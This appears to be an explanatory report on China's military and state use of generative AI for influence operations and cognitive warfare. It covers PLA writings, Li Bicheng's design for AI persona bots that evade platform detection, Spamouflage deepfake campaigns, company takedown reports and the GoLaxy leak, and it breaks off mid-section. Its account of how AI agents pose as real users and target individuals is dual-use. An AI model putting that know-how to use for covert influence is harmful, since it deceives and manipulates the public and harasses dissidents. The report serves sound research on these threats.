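# China's military and state use of AI for influence operations and cognitive warfare

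## What do Chinese military writers mean by cognitive domain operations, and what do they want AI for?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a foreign or domestic public believes or does, often with its source hidden. States have long used leaflets, radio and planted newspaper stories for this. Much of the work now happens on social media, where one operator can pose as many people. Cognitive warfare is a broader term for conflict aimed at how people perceive, reason and decide. *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a Japanese defence-institute paper on the Chinese military's version, cites recent research that drew on American, Chinese and Russian cases and found no definition of the term that holds worldwide. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, uses the term cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) for its own concept of influencing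 an adversary's mind in peace and in war.

The PLA is one of several Chinese bodies that run influence operations. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, told a commission that advises the US Congress that the others likely include the party's Propaganda Department and United Front Work Department, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, the Ministry of State Security (the main civilian intelligence agency) and the Ministry of Public Security (the police). American prosecutors have tied campaigns against dissidents abroad to the police ministry, according to SCSP's *Decoding China’s AI-Powered ‘Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare’* (2024), a think-tank study. Private firms do some of the work too. Taiwan's top intelligence agency reported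 that party, state and military bodies enlisted IT and marketing companies against the island in 2025, according to Fang (2026), *China Employs ‘Government-Civilian Partnership’ in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says*. Two names that often come up in this field are Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing network of fake accounts, and GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI firm whose internal files leaked.

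Base 311, also called Unit 61716, is the only PLA unit publicly known to specialise in influence operations, and its main target is Taiwan. It belonged to the Strategic Support Force, which Beijing dissolved in April 2024. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) places psychological and influence operations in the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which presumably now includes Base 311.

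The Chinese military literature on influence operations is plentiful and fairly explicit, but it is evidence of ideas and intentions, not of whether operations were carried out or changed anyone's mind. Most of it reaches English readers through a small group of RAND analysts, especially Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who choose what to translate.

### From the three warfares to the cognitive domain

In the mid-2000s the PLA organised its influence work under the "three warfares": psychological warfare against an enemy's morale, public opinion warfare through the media, and legal warfare, which uses law to make one's own side look legitimate. Manipulating people online counted as a branch of public opinion warfare. From the late 2010s cognitive domain operations began to absorb all of this. Proponents of the new concept divide conflict into physical, information and cognitive domains, whereas older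 theory divided it into land, sea and air, and later also space and cyberspace. Some of them argue that the cognitive domain now matters most, because a war ends when somebody decides to give up, and bringing about that decision directly requires much less destruction.

*Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) traces the Chinese military's idea of a cognitive domain to a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress on "network centric warfare", the idea of linking forces through shared data. The report added a cognitive domain to the physical and informational ones. The paper sorts the Chinese research that followed into three phases. Around 2005, PLA writers focused mostly on how commanders make decisions in wartime, and they did not see the internet as the main way to influence them. Between 2013 and 2016, they wrote about China's own vulnerability, fearing that the United States would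 use the internet, and then social media, to undermine party rule. From about 2016, they applied the idea to foreign populations, in peacetime as well as war.

Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, supplied much of the vocabulary. He wrote of "mind superiority" (制脑权), by analogy with the sea, air and information superiority already deemed necessary for victory in PLA doctrine. In a 2014 interview with the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, he named four tactics for achieving it. "Perception manipulation" works through propaganda narratives. "Cutting off historical memory" leaves a population open to new values. "Changing the paradigm of thinking" targets elites and their ideology, and "deconstructing symbols" attacks national identity. Zeng's model was American subversion of the Soviet Union during the Cold War, so the list describes what he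 thinks the United States did to the Soviet Union and could do to China, but it also serves as a plan for attacking other countries.

*PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* (Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023) finds that the PLA first took an interest in social media for defensive reasons. Protesters in Iran in 2009 and across the Arab world in 2011 had organised on American platforms, and China had faced unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang shortly before. The 2015 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook, accused unnamed countries of using Twitter and Facebook to set off "color revolutions". PLA authors then began studying other countries' wars for techniques. One noted that the Israeli military had a team collecting material for social media before the 2014 Gaza war began. Another claimed that social media's influence in the 2020 fighting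 between Armenia and Azerbaijan "surpassed even the actual war".

Cognitive domain operations cover more than propaganda. PLA writers divide them into "reading", "controlling", "resembling" and "strengthening" the brain. "Resembling" means building computers that imitate the brain, and "strengthening" means improving one's own soldiers. A 2018 framework from Zeng's university includes using microwaves and light to confuse an enemy, and hiding subliminal messages in ordinary content. The newest addition is "cognitive modelling", which T.wai (2026) describes as an attempt to build working models of attention, memory and decision-making from psychology, neuroscience and neural networks. Very little of this relates to fake accounts, and the part that does is the older practice of public opinion warfare with better tools.

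Cognitive domain operations are not settled doctrine. The PLA's official dictionary of military terms contains none of the vocabulary, because it dates from 2011, before the terms became popular. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* lists new domains of war, including the deep sea, the polar regions and biology, but not the cognitive domain. Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes those who put cognition first as one group of researchers within the PLA.

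### What they wanted before ChatGPT

PLA writers wanted machines to produce deceptive content well before the technology could do it. Since at least 2005, they have written about "synthetic information" (合成信息), which is false content built with some genuine material. In 2011, researchers proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead the other side's decision-makers. They were describing what would later be called a deepfake, an AI-made recording that passes for the real person.

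In a 2018 article, computer engineers at Base 311 wrote that the PLA had done little research on equipment for cognitive domain operations on mainstream social networks and needed better big-data analysis, language processing and deep learning. They wanted these for synthetic speech, subliminal messaging, online propaganda and tracking the mood of internet users. They also raised the possibility of buying or renting equipment from civilian companies, to save money while keeping the work secret. The article named Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan. It was drafted in May and published in October. Taiwan held local elections in November, and Taiwanese officials then accused the Strategic Support Force of interfering through social media, but offered no public evidence. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish a link between the article and the alleged interference.

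Other PLA authors worked on the human side of the same problem. In 2017, a graduate student at a military political institute explained how to alter mainland Mandarin so that posts on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, would sound local. In 2018, a second group at Base 311 recommended joining existing Facebook communities, chatting about harmless things, avoiding attention, and introducing the political message when the moment comes. The advice is sensible, but following it takes a lot of labor because people have to keep chatting in the right dialect for months.

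*The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023) reports that PLA researchers routinely complain of having too few staff who speak foreign languages and understand foreign societies. Translation software can turn Chinese into grammatical English, but it can't show staff how a particular American or Taiwanese talks, jokes and complains. China's internet controls make this harder to learn because they cut most Chinese people off from the platforms where those conversations happen. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, voice or video on request, could help because it learned from the conversations that the controls block.

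PLA researchers also want AI to work out what audiences think. In 2021 a team from the National University of Defense Technology and the Strategic Support Force trained several models on the Twitter activity of 21 prominent American politicians. They used the models to predict how 20 sitting senators and governors viewed China and to sort them into four factions. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an early Google language model, did best, and the team had intelligence analysts check the results. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads the study as preparation for choosing which politicians to help and which to oppose, though the researchers mention only helping analysts assess American politics.

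### Li Bicheng's design

The fullest Chinese proposal comes from Li Bicheng, who spent his career at PLA research institutions until 2016 and is now a professor at Huaqiao University. He no longer claims a military affiliation, but he still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding. In 2016 he called for the ability to conduct "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance", and began designing a system to do both.

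His 2019 article, written with a colleague from Base 311, starts from a complaint. The PLA's fake accounts posted mechanically. They took no account of personality, occupation or age and had, in his words, "no individuality or simulation of human characteristics", so platforms found and deleted them. Li and his co-authors wanted to replace hand-run sockpuppets with software agents, each of them a persona, an invented online identity run as if it were a real person. Marcellino and colleagues list five things such an agent should do:

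1. receive a picture of current opinion, and orders, from a command centre;
2. pick a text-generating model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and write posts with a consistent character;
3. adjust its timing and methods as opinion shifts;
4. publish the posts according to set habits of behaviour;
5. coordinate with other agents.

In 2019 the second item was the main obstacle, since no available model could write convincingly in character. Li was still working on it in January 2023, when he published a method for putting more emotion into generated text using BERT, a model that was already a generation behind. Later language models more or less solved the problem. Marcellino and colleagues think these models could also help with timing, posting and coordination, since a model can plan a task, try it and revise. In their view the main change is in "the plausibility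 of the messenger rather than the message". A lie can be more believable without being better written if it comes from an account with two years of ordinary posts about, for example, a dog and a football team.

Li kept a role for humans in the system, which takes its orders from a command centre. *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a book-length RAND study by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, partly covers that role. Li's design is public, and he has links to Base 311, the one unit that would want it, but it is not known whether anyone there built it.

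### The articles of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but PLA authors seem to have paid it little attention until March 2023. They then wrote a good deal about it in a few months, mostly fitting it to tactics they already had in mind.

In 2022, two PLA researchers argued that China "must have the courage" to use social bots, programs that run social media accounts, against Western critics, flooding an enemy's networks to drown out everything else. In April 2023, Zhou Zhongyuan and co-authors, from a state electronics company that supplies the PLA with command systems, described a less conspicuous bot, based on ChatGPT, that could hold long conversations and answer other people's posts. Once its makers had given it a personality and a political position, it could blend in and become one of the internet's "cognitive shaping tools," harder to spot than the human-run kind.

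In June, Chen Changxiao and colleagues described "precision cognitive attacks" (精准认知攻击), in which the operator collects data on individuals, profiles their preferences, has an AI model write material to match, and delivers it to each person or small group. The same method could seal people into what Chinese writers call information cocoons, splitting a society into small groups that are no longer exposed to one another's views. Chen's team noted that the older way of doing this was costly and easy to detect because it depended on topics that were already trending, whereas a model could start from the individual.

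PLA writers recognize that the technology has limits. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, warned in the *PLA Daily* in March 2023 against both underestimating and overestimating generative AI, and pointed to problems with training data, trust and transparency. Another article in the newspaper noted that models invent information and miss puns and historical allusions, which is a weakness in a tool meant to pass for a native speaker. Zhou's team estimated that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT and military suppliers further behind. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought that estimate might have been outdated within a year, and that the gap was less important because even the original ChatGPT would have been more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs.

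Politics may be the harder constraint, because Chinese influence operations, even covert ones abroad, tend to stay within talking points that are acceptable at home. An unrestricted model will eventually produce something forbidden. Chinese experts reported, for example, that ChatGPT answered "China" when they asked where COVID-19 began. But training a model to be politically safe will probably make it perform worse. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that models that conform to party ideology could also make the PLA's intelligence analysis less objective.

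### How much the writings prove

Many of the most alarming passages are accusations against the United States. In a July 2023 article about risks to China's national security, Zhang Guangsheng wrote that generative AI can forge a politician's face, voice and emotions and tailor content to that politician's preferences. Zhang accuses Washington of building an "influence machine" and cites American treatment of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as an example of an AI-assisted attack on a leader. The article can be read as a plan for China's own operations or as an expression of fear about American ones, and the text alone is not enough to tell which reading is right.

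PLA writers' fear of American influence operations seems sincere. ChinaTalk's *The PLA on Generative AI* translates an April 2023 commentary, written for the PLA's public social media brand, that ties American controls on technology exports to historical grievances and to worry about colour revolutions. PLA authors can also cite press reports of covert American social media accounts and of a Pentagon review of them. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Pentagon's 2024 report said the PLA believes it needs cognitive warfare tools to counter American narratives aimed at the party. But the fear's sincerity is not evidence of restraint, and Chinese authors regularly use the fear to justify acting. Beauchamp-Mustafaga recommended an independent assessment of whether American information efforts bring a net benefit, given the risk that they drive Chinese ones.

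There are also fewer distinct ideas than articles, because some texts were published twice. Chen's appeared in two journals, in June and July 2023, and Zhou reused his April article in a second journal that July. Beauchamp-Mustafaga counted at least two PLA articles that explicitly call for the PLA to adopt social bots, a small number for a literature of this size. He found none proposing that China build its own public models with a deliberate pro-party slant, although domestic censorship may produce that slant anyway.

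It is unclear whether the PLA has acted on these writings. RAND's 2023 commentary *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* describes Li's articles as a "harbinger" of a coming flood of AI-assisted operations. But four months later, in February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that there was "no direct evidence" of the PLA using generative AI for influence operations. He suggested that open sources might be too limited to show it, that the PLA might be slow to adopt the technology, or that it might have decided the technology was not worth it. He also noted that researchers in the Strategic Support Force, who would probably support such a project, had published little on the subject. His finding applies only to the military, since other China-linked operators had begun using generative AI by then.

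American officials have since gone a little further. The intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, as reported in Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, said the PLA "likely" planned to use large language models to create fake news and imitate personas. The Pentagon's December 2025 report, as quoted in DefenseScoop (2025), said Beijing "almost certainly" treats cognitive domain operations as a key part of its pressure on Taiwan. But the same report identifies the PLA's core operational concept as multi-domain precision warfare, which uses data and AI to find and strike weak points in the American military system.

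Reviews of the wider literature reach similar conclusions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. It found that Chinese military writers wanted AI mainly for logistics and for finding and hitting targets faster. Koichiro Takagi, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, has also moved towards this view. His earlier paper, *The Future of China's Cognitive Warfare*, relayed senior PLA officers' claims that they would one day influence an enemy's brain directly. *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, March 2026) analysed *PLA Daily* theory essays from 2023 and 2024, and judged that the most ambitious ideas, such as intimidating elites and manipulating senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical". The essays focused on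 situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons, and used "cognitive operations" to mean mass persuasion.

A March 2025 article is evidence that Chinese military interest in cognitive operations is not fading. It appeared in *Military Art*, a restricted journal overseen by the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and discussed "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare". Small Wars Journal's *China’s New Vision for Capturing Taipei* (2026) summarises an analysis by Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Howard Wang, who think the article shows how planners might combine physical and cognitive attacks to force Taipei into a quick surrender. Although it describes only a concept, the article deserves more weight than a newspaper essay because it was written for internal readers, which gives its writers less reason to perform for outsiders.

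Work on AI agents that steer opinion has spread to civilian researchers. *Towards Efficient Optimization of Multi-Agent Social Simulation*, from Beihang University in Beijing, tests "Guiding Agents", which are language models that look up facts, write persuasive posts and release them into a simulated social network. Deploying a mix of these agents reduced negative sentiment and polarisation. Chinese police researchers have something similar in mind. According to Chen, in *China’s internet police losing man-versus-machine duel on social media*, bots were wearing out the human censors, and one possible response was an AI-driven opinion leader. These agents clearly resemble Li's, but the Beihang team ran theirs only in simulation, and the police were thinking about Chinese users.

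## What have China-linked operations done with AI, and did anyone respond?

In late 2022, analysts at Graphika, an American company that maps online communities, noticed two unusual videos that Spamouflage accounts were promoting on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Graphika had been exposing this network since 2019. A typical Spamouflage video lasted two or three minutes and combined stock pictures and news clips with a robotic English voice reading a pro-Beijing script. Fake accounts then spread it. The two new videos followed the same pattern but added news anchors.

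Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, identifies the anchors as AI-generated avatars. They presented two videos for "Wolf News", an outlet that probably never existed. One accused the US government of answering gun violence with empty rhetoric, and the other stressed how important US-China cooperation is to the world economy. The analysts first took the presenters for paid actors, since an unrelated operation in Pakistan had hired people to read its scripts. Then a reverse image search found the same faces in marketing videos in several languages. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the man says he is an avatar. Both were stock characters, "Jason" and "Anna", from Synthesia, a British company whose AI video service started at $30 a month and prohibited political content.

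No video drew more than 300 views, and the scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, but Graphika had never before seen a state-aligned operation use video of people who did not exist. The AI-made media it had previously found in influence operations consisted of still faces for fake profiles and misleading edits of real people. Jack Stubbs, a Graphika vice president, told AFP in a story carried by Hong Kong Free Press that the videos were otherwise much like the network's usual spam. The operators could now create a presenter cheaply and in minutes. Within weeks, unidentified people were using the same tools to make political videos about Burkina Faso.

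A view count is the crudest measure of effect, because operators can buy views or generate them with their own accounts. Organic engagement, meaning views, likes and replies from real users, is better evidence, but usually only the platform can distinguish it from fake engagement. Analysts also look for breakout, when a story spreads to other platforms, appears in the press or is repeated by politicians. A change of opinion matters most, but detecting one takes surveys or experiments that compare people who saw the material with people who didn't. Nearly all the published evidence on Chinese operations concerns views, organic engagement and breakout.

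In August 2023, Meta tied the Spamouflage network to Chinese law enforcement. It removed 7,704 accounts and 954 Pages from Facebook, according to Axios' *Meta takes down largest online influence network in history* (2023). The network had spread across more than 50 websites without gaining a large following, WQCS (2023) reported, and its operators seemed to be pasting comments from a numbered list. Since then, the firmest attributions have also been to the police or private contractors, not to Base 311, the PLA's influence unit.

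Google, which calls the network Dragonbridge, has published the most detailed figures on its audience. Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, wrote that Google disabled over 57,000 of the network's YouTube channels in 2023, and that 80% of them had no subscribers. Of more than 900,000 videos that Google suspended, 30% had no views and over 65% had fewer than 100. Up to 300,000 videos therefore had 100 views or more, but Google could see which accounts belonged together and found that almost all the engagement came from the network itself.

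### Taiwan's election of January 2024

On 2 January 2024, eleven days before Taiwan's presidential election, Spamouflage began its largest known AI campaign up to that time. Its accounts flooded social media with links to "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Someone had uploaded it to Zenodo, a repository for research data. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, has tracked these networks for years. Its *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) reports that the remaining metadata pointed to a Chinese word processor rarely used outside the mainland.

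To reach people who would not read the 318-page document, the operators posted at least 490 YouTube videos about it between 4 and 10 January, many with AI-generated hosts reading the allegations as news. ASPI traced the videos to ordinary commercial products, including an American avatar service and two Chinese apps. Butler wrote that some hosts looked real at first glance, while others were obvious computer animation. YouTube terminated the channels, and Google found practically no engagement from real users. Taiwanese newspapers covered the campaign but noted that few people had watched.

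Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) describes Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election as the first time the company had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. On election day, the China-linked network Spamouflage posted fake audio of Foxconn founder Terry Gou endorsing a candidate. Gou had left the race in November and had endorsed nobody. YouTube acted before the recordings reached many people. Spamouflage also made AI memes counting down the days to the ruling party's defeat, but wrote them in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China but not in Taiwan. Microsoft titled this part of its report "AI surges (but fails to sway)", but it had no polling on the content's effect and inferred the failure from low reach.

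A forged DNA test was more successful than the anchors. A different group, probably also from China, posted it on a hacking forum to make it appear that Lai Ching-te, the ruling party's candidate, had an illegitimate child. Fake accounts mentioned the story nearly 20,000 times, mostly on the eve of the vote, and the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported the allegation as the posts peaked. ASPI does not mention any use of AI in this campaign. Lai won, but his party lost its majority in the legislature. ASPI thought that loss was more likely due to voters' unhappiness with domestic policy and the cost of living, and that the operations probably had minimal impact. It said that judging their effect properly would take more research on what Taiwanese people thought before the vote.

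### The campaign with 120 million views

At least one of these operations seems to have reached a large audience. ASPI's *Shadow Play* (2023) describes at least 30 YouTube channels that had posted more than 4,500 videos since mid-2022 and drawn just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. They averaged about 27,000 views per video, whereas most Spamouflage videos got fewer than 100. The channels argued that China was winning the technology war, that American alliances were breaking up, and that the dollar was weak. Several claimed that China had made a one-nanometre chip without a lithography machine.

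The makers had chosen a better format, the video essay, which is popular on YouTube and has an unseen narrator making an argument over pictures. An AI voice is less of a giveaway there than an AI face is in a news studio. Some of the channels also used avatars, including one from Synthesia and one from the Chinese company Sogou.

ASPI could not tell whether the views were real, bought or a mixture, and asked YouTube to investigate. Even if 90% were fake, 12 million would be real. ASPI did see signs of a genuine audience in the comments. American and Canadian companies had also sponsored one channel's videos, presumably because they believed people were watching. At least one story, about Iran switching to China's satellite navigation system, began to spread on X within hours of appearing on YouTube.

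The evidence for who ran Shadow Play is much weaker than the evidence for the size of its audience. ASPI thought the operator probably spoke Mandarin, but the behaviour did not closely match that of any known state actor. It preliminarily suggested that this could be a commercial operator with some degree of state direction, funding or encouragement. YouTube removed 19 of the channels within a day of hearing from ASPI, ten for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and nine for spam, which supports the finding of deception but doesn't help identify who was responsible. Profit alone might explain much of the operation, since videos about Chinese technological triumphs have an audience and YouTube channels can earn money from their viewers. ASPI also has a funder with an interest in the subject, as the US State Department paid for its earlier study of Chinese networks, Zhang, Hoja and Latimore's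 *Gaming public opinion* (2023). Shadow Play is good evidence that AI-made, pro-Beijing video can find a large audience, but weak evidence that the Chinese state has found one. Nobody measured whether the viewers changed their minds or already agreed.

Spamouflage itself had a smaller success on X. Some of its accounts tried to look like real people by posing as Americans, joining groups of users who agree to follow one another, and copying real people's posts. They also added AI images. Mandiant, Google's security firm, saw more engagement there from apparently real users than the network normally gets, but AI was only one of the tactics involved.

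### What OpenAI and Meta found in 2026

AI companies can see how operators work, not just the posts that platforms see. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that Chinese propagandists had used ChatGPT to write social media posts and then performance reviews about those posts for their bosses.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) says the company banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to spread negative comments about her, send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, accuse her of far-right leanings, and stir up anger over the cost of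 living and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the operation, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found small quantities of it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. The memes posted with it matched the report's themes. Many of the accounts dated from late October. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. By late November, no video on the YouTube channel that used the hashtag had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. Most posts on X had no engagement. According to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in its first few days, so some of the activity was already gone.

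The user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the police called "cyber special operations". One report claimed that the user's province alone had 300 operators, and others referred to similar teams elsewhere. The reports also described teams using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with models run on their own machines. One named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, it limits what any American company can learn or prevent, because no outside company monitors what people ask a downloaded model.

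These reports may be exaggerated, since officials wrote them for their superiors, but several details check out. The hashtag was rare and did appear online. The fake obituary that the user described for the dissident Jie Lijian matched a campaign that Voice of America had covered in 2023. OpenAI had already connected a website in the reports to Spamouflage. The most useful figure reflects poorly on its author, since fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts that the unit made on over 200 Western platforms, or about 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

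An unrelated Russian case in the same document comes close to a natural experiment on what AI adds. A Russian operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. One got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts mattered more than the AI text. This fits what the RAND analysts expected, which was that generative AI would help mainly by making the messenger more plausible. But building a following takes time, even for an operator with unlimited text.

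OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two more groups of accounts. One probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans on X, where they posted comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories. They also wrote a plan for Facebook that included personas built from everyday life, backup accounts and advertising. The plan resembles what Base 311 authors recommended in 2018. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons of Donald Trump and specified that Xi Jinping should not appear. Their vocabulary suggested a link to the police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

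OpenAI rated this activity one out of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, because it stayed on a single platform with no breakout. Most posts had little or no engagement. OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it depends on data centres and some of the accounts had spread false claims about its security. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and AI supporters that foreigners were meddling in the data centre debate. The findings show an attempt to meddle but otherwise give those claims little support. Americans were already worried about their electricity bills, and OpenAI found no sign that the operation had shifted their opinions.

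The China-linked network with the largest following in the 2026 company reports may not have used AI. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in March, describes 154 Facebook accounts and 23 Pages aimed at Taiwan. The network presented Pages with names like "Taiwan Gossip Net" as the work of Taiwanese volunteers and invited people to send in anonymous complaints about public affairs. It had its own Android app and spent around $15,000 on advertising. About 93,000 accounts followed its Pages, but Meta does not say how many were real or how many came through the ads. The entry doesn't mention AI, although the same report describes a Pakistani military network's AI tools in detail.

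By August, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had found generative AI in every influence network it covered. The report does not list China as a country of origin for any of them, so the finding is about influence operations in general. Meta still caught these networks by their behaviour and technical traces, which better text and pictures do not hide.

Another piece of direct evidence came from Taiwan in 2026, when someone at a Chinese content farm, a site that churns out articles for clicks, accidentally pasted part of an AI prompt into a post. The prompt was to rewrite an article for Taiwanese readers, in traditional characters and within 500 words. Jao (2026), in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, explains that the line disappeared within two minutes but stayed in the post's edit history, where a team led by the political scientist Austin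 Wang found it. This is firm evidence that someone used AI to write specifically for Taiwan, but it doesn't show who ordered the article or whether anybody read it.

### Taiwan's count, and Beijing's answer

Taiwan's National Security Bureau told lawmakers in October 2026 that China had spread more than 2.5 million "disputed or false" items online in the first nine months of the year, up about 48% from over 1.69 million in the same months of 2025. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026), the bureau said Beijing was using AI to make videos and to collect information on candidates and polls before the November elections for mayors and magistrates.

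The number is a count of items that the bureau detected and blamed on China, not of people reached. If a thousand accounts copy one claim, that could add a thousand items. The count doesn't separate AI-made items from the rest, and "disputed" items can include opinions and half-truths as well as fabrications. Better detection would also raise the total even if China did nothing new. A rise of 48% probably does mean more activity, particularly before an election. But as generative AI brings the cost of producing posts close to zero, the number of posts becomes a weaker measure of influence.

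China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to the October report. Beijing has previously denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation, but these general denials do not address specific evidence, such as a hashtag that appears first in a police status report and then on Pixiv. Beijing also offered no immediate comment on the Wolf News videos. A few weeks before Graphika published, China had begun requiring deepfake services to check their users' identities and label what they make, and the government had called deepfakes a danger to national security.

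### If persuasion is not the aim

The low engagement figures may measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* rejects likes and retweets as a measure of Chinese operations and stresses repression and coercion instead. Jao suggests that the aim is to distract people and leave them unwilling to believe anything.

Low public engagement matters least for harassment, which can do harm even if it reaches only its target. The police user OpenAI identified described posting abuse at Hui Bo, a critic of the party on X, provoking him into arguing back, and then reporting his replies by the thousand. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up many impostor accounts. The user also described operators posing as American immigration officers to frighten a dissident in the United States. Some reports claimed that targets had lost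 followers or stopped posting. OpenAI could not verify this, and Hui and two other prominent targets were still active in late November. AI seems to have played a supporting part, such as faking screenshots for complaints to platforms, while most of the work was ordinary bullying by a large staff.

Distraction is a weaker explanation for most of these campaigns. Jao cites research by the Harvard political scientist Gary King and colleagues, but they studied posts that the Chinese government wrote for its own citizens on Chinese platforms, where it can also delete competing posts. It lacks that control abroad, and a video with four views reaches too few people to distract the public. Flooding can still work in a small space, such as the search results for one person's name or the replies under one account.

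The claim that these campaigns spread general distrust is the hardest to test, because none of these investigations measured trust before and after a campaign. Without that measurement, any result fits the theory, since even an unpopular fake can be said to teach people to doubt everything. Opinion data are rare and thin. German Marshall Fund's *The Online Assault Against Taiwan* cites polling from around the time of a large Chinese military drill, when a false story claimed that Beijing was about to evacuate its citizens from the island. 78% of Taiwanese said they were not afraid, and 17% said they were. This suggests that the scare failed, but there was no comparison with people who had not seen the story. The same article warns that a steady stream of falsehoods could still shift opinion slowly. That is plausible, but a single poll could not detect it.

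The posting may also continue because superiors judge the operators by how much they produce. The police reports seen by OpenAI counted posts, accounts and platforms, and other operators had ChatGPT write up their work for their bosses. An office judged by output will keep posting whether or not anyone sees the posts, and AI makes the quota easier to meet.

ASPI warned in 2023 that influence operations could poison the data that companies use to train language models. A page with no readers could then still affect what a chatbot tells millions of people, and view counts would not capture that influence. Meta now filters content from known influence operations out of its training data.

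## What do the GoLaxy documents show, and what do they leave unproven?

In April 2025, a security researcher sent a link to a set of PDFs, nearly all in Mandarin, to Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technologist at Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein at first took them for spam. Then he saw photographs of prominent Americans among the technical diagrams and began pasting passages into a language model. He asked for help from Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan. Benson was "very skeptical" at first and wanted more time with the files.

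The 399 pages appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the leaker seemed to be an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions. Goldstein and Benson announced the find in an August 2025 guest essay for the same newspaper, which also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*. Goldstein then briefed reporters at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. In September, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced that it would release the documents. Goldstein and Benson put them online in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so anyone who reads Chinese can check others' claims about them.

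The files include presentation slides, technical schematics, internal briefs and a list of partner companies. Most have no date, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. In much of this material, GoLaxy is describing its products to customers or to itself, which is weak evidence of how well they work. A vendor has an incentive to present a plan as a finished system, and an official who buys propaganda software can't easily tell whether it has persuaded anyone. GoLaxy wrote, for example, that its system had "already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments", without naming a department, an effect or a date. The files are more believable where they are unflattering, as when they mention a shortage of money, because a company has little reason to invent problems for itself.

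### The Smart Propaganda System

The main product in the files is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which combines monitoring, targeting, writing and posting. For monitoring, GoLaxy claimed to collect tens of millions of pieces of data, including posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. The software would search these for swings in public opinion and for the arguments of particular influential people, some of whom Beijing would want to amplify and others to rebut.

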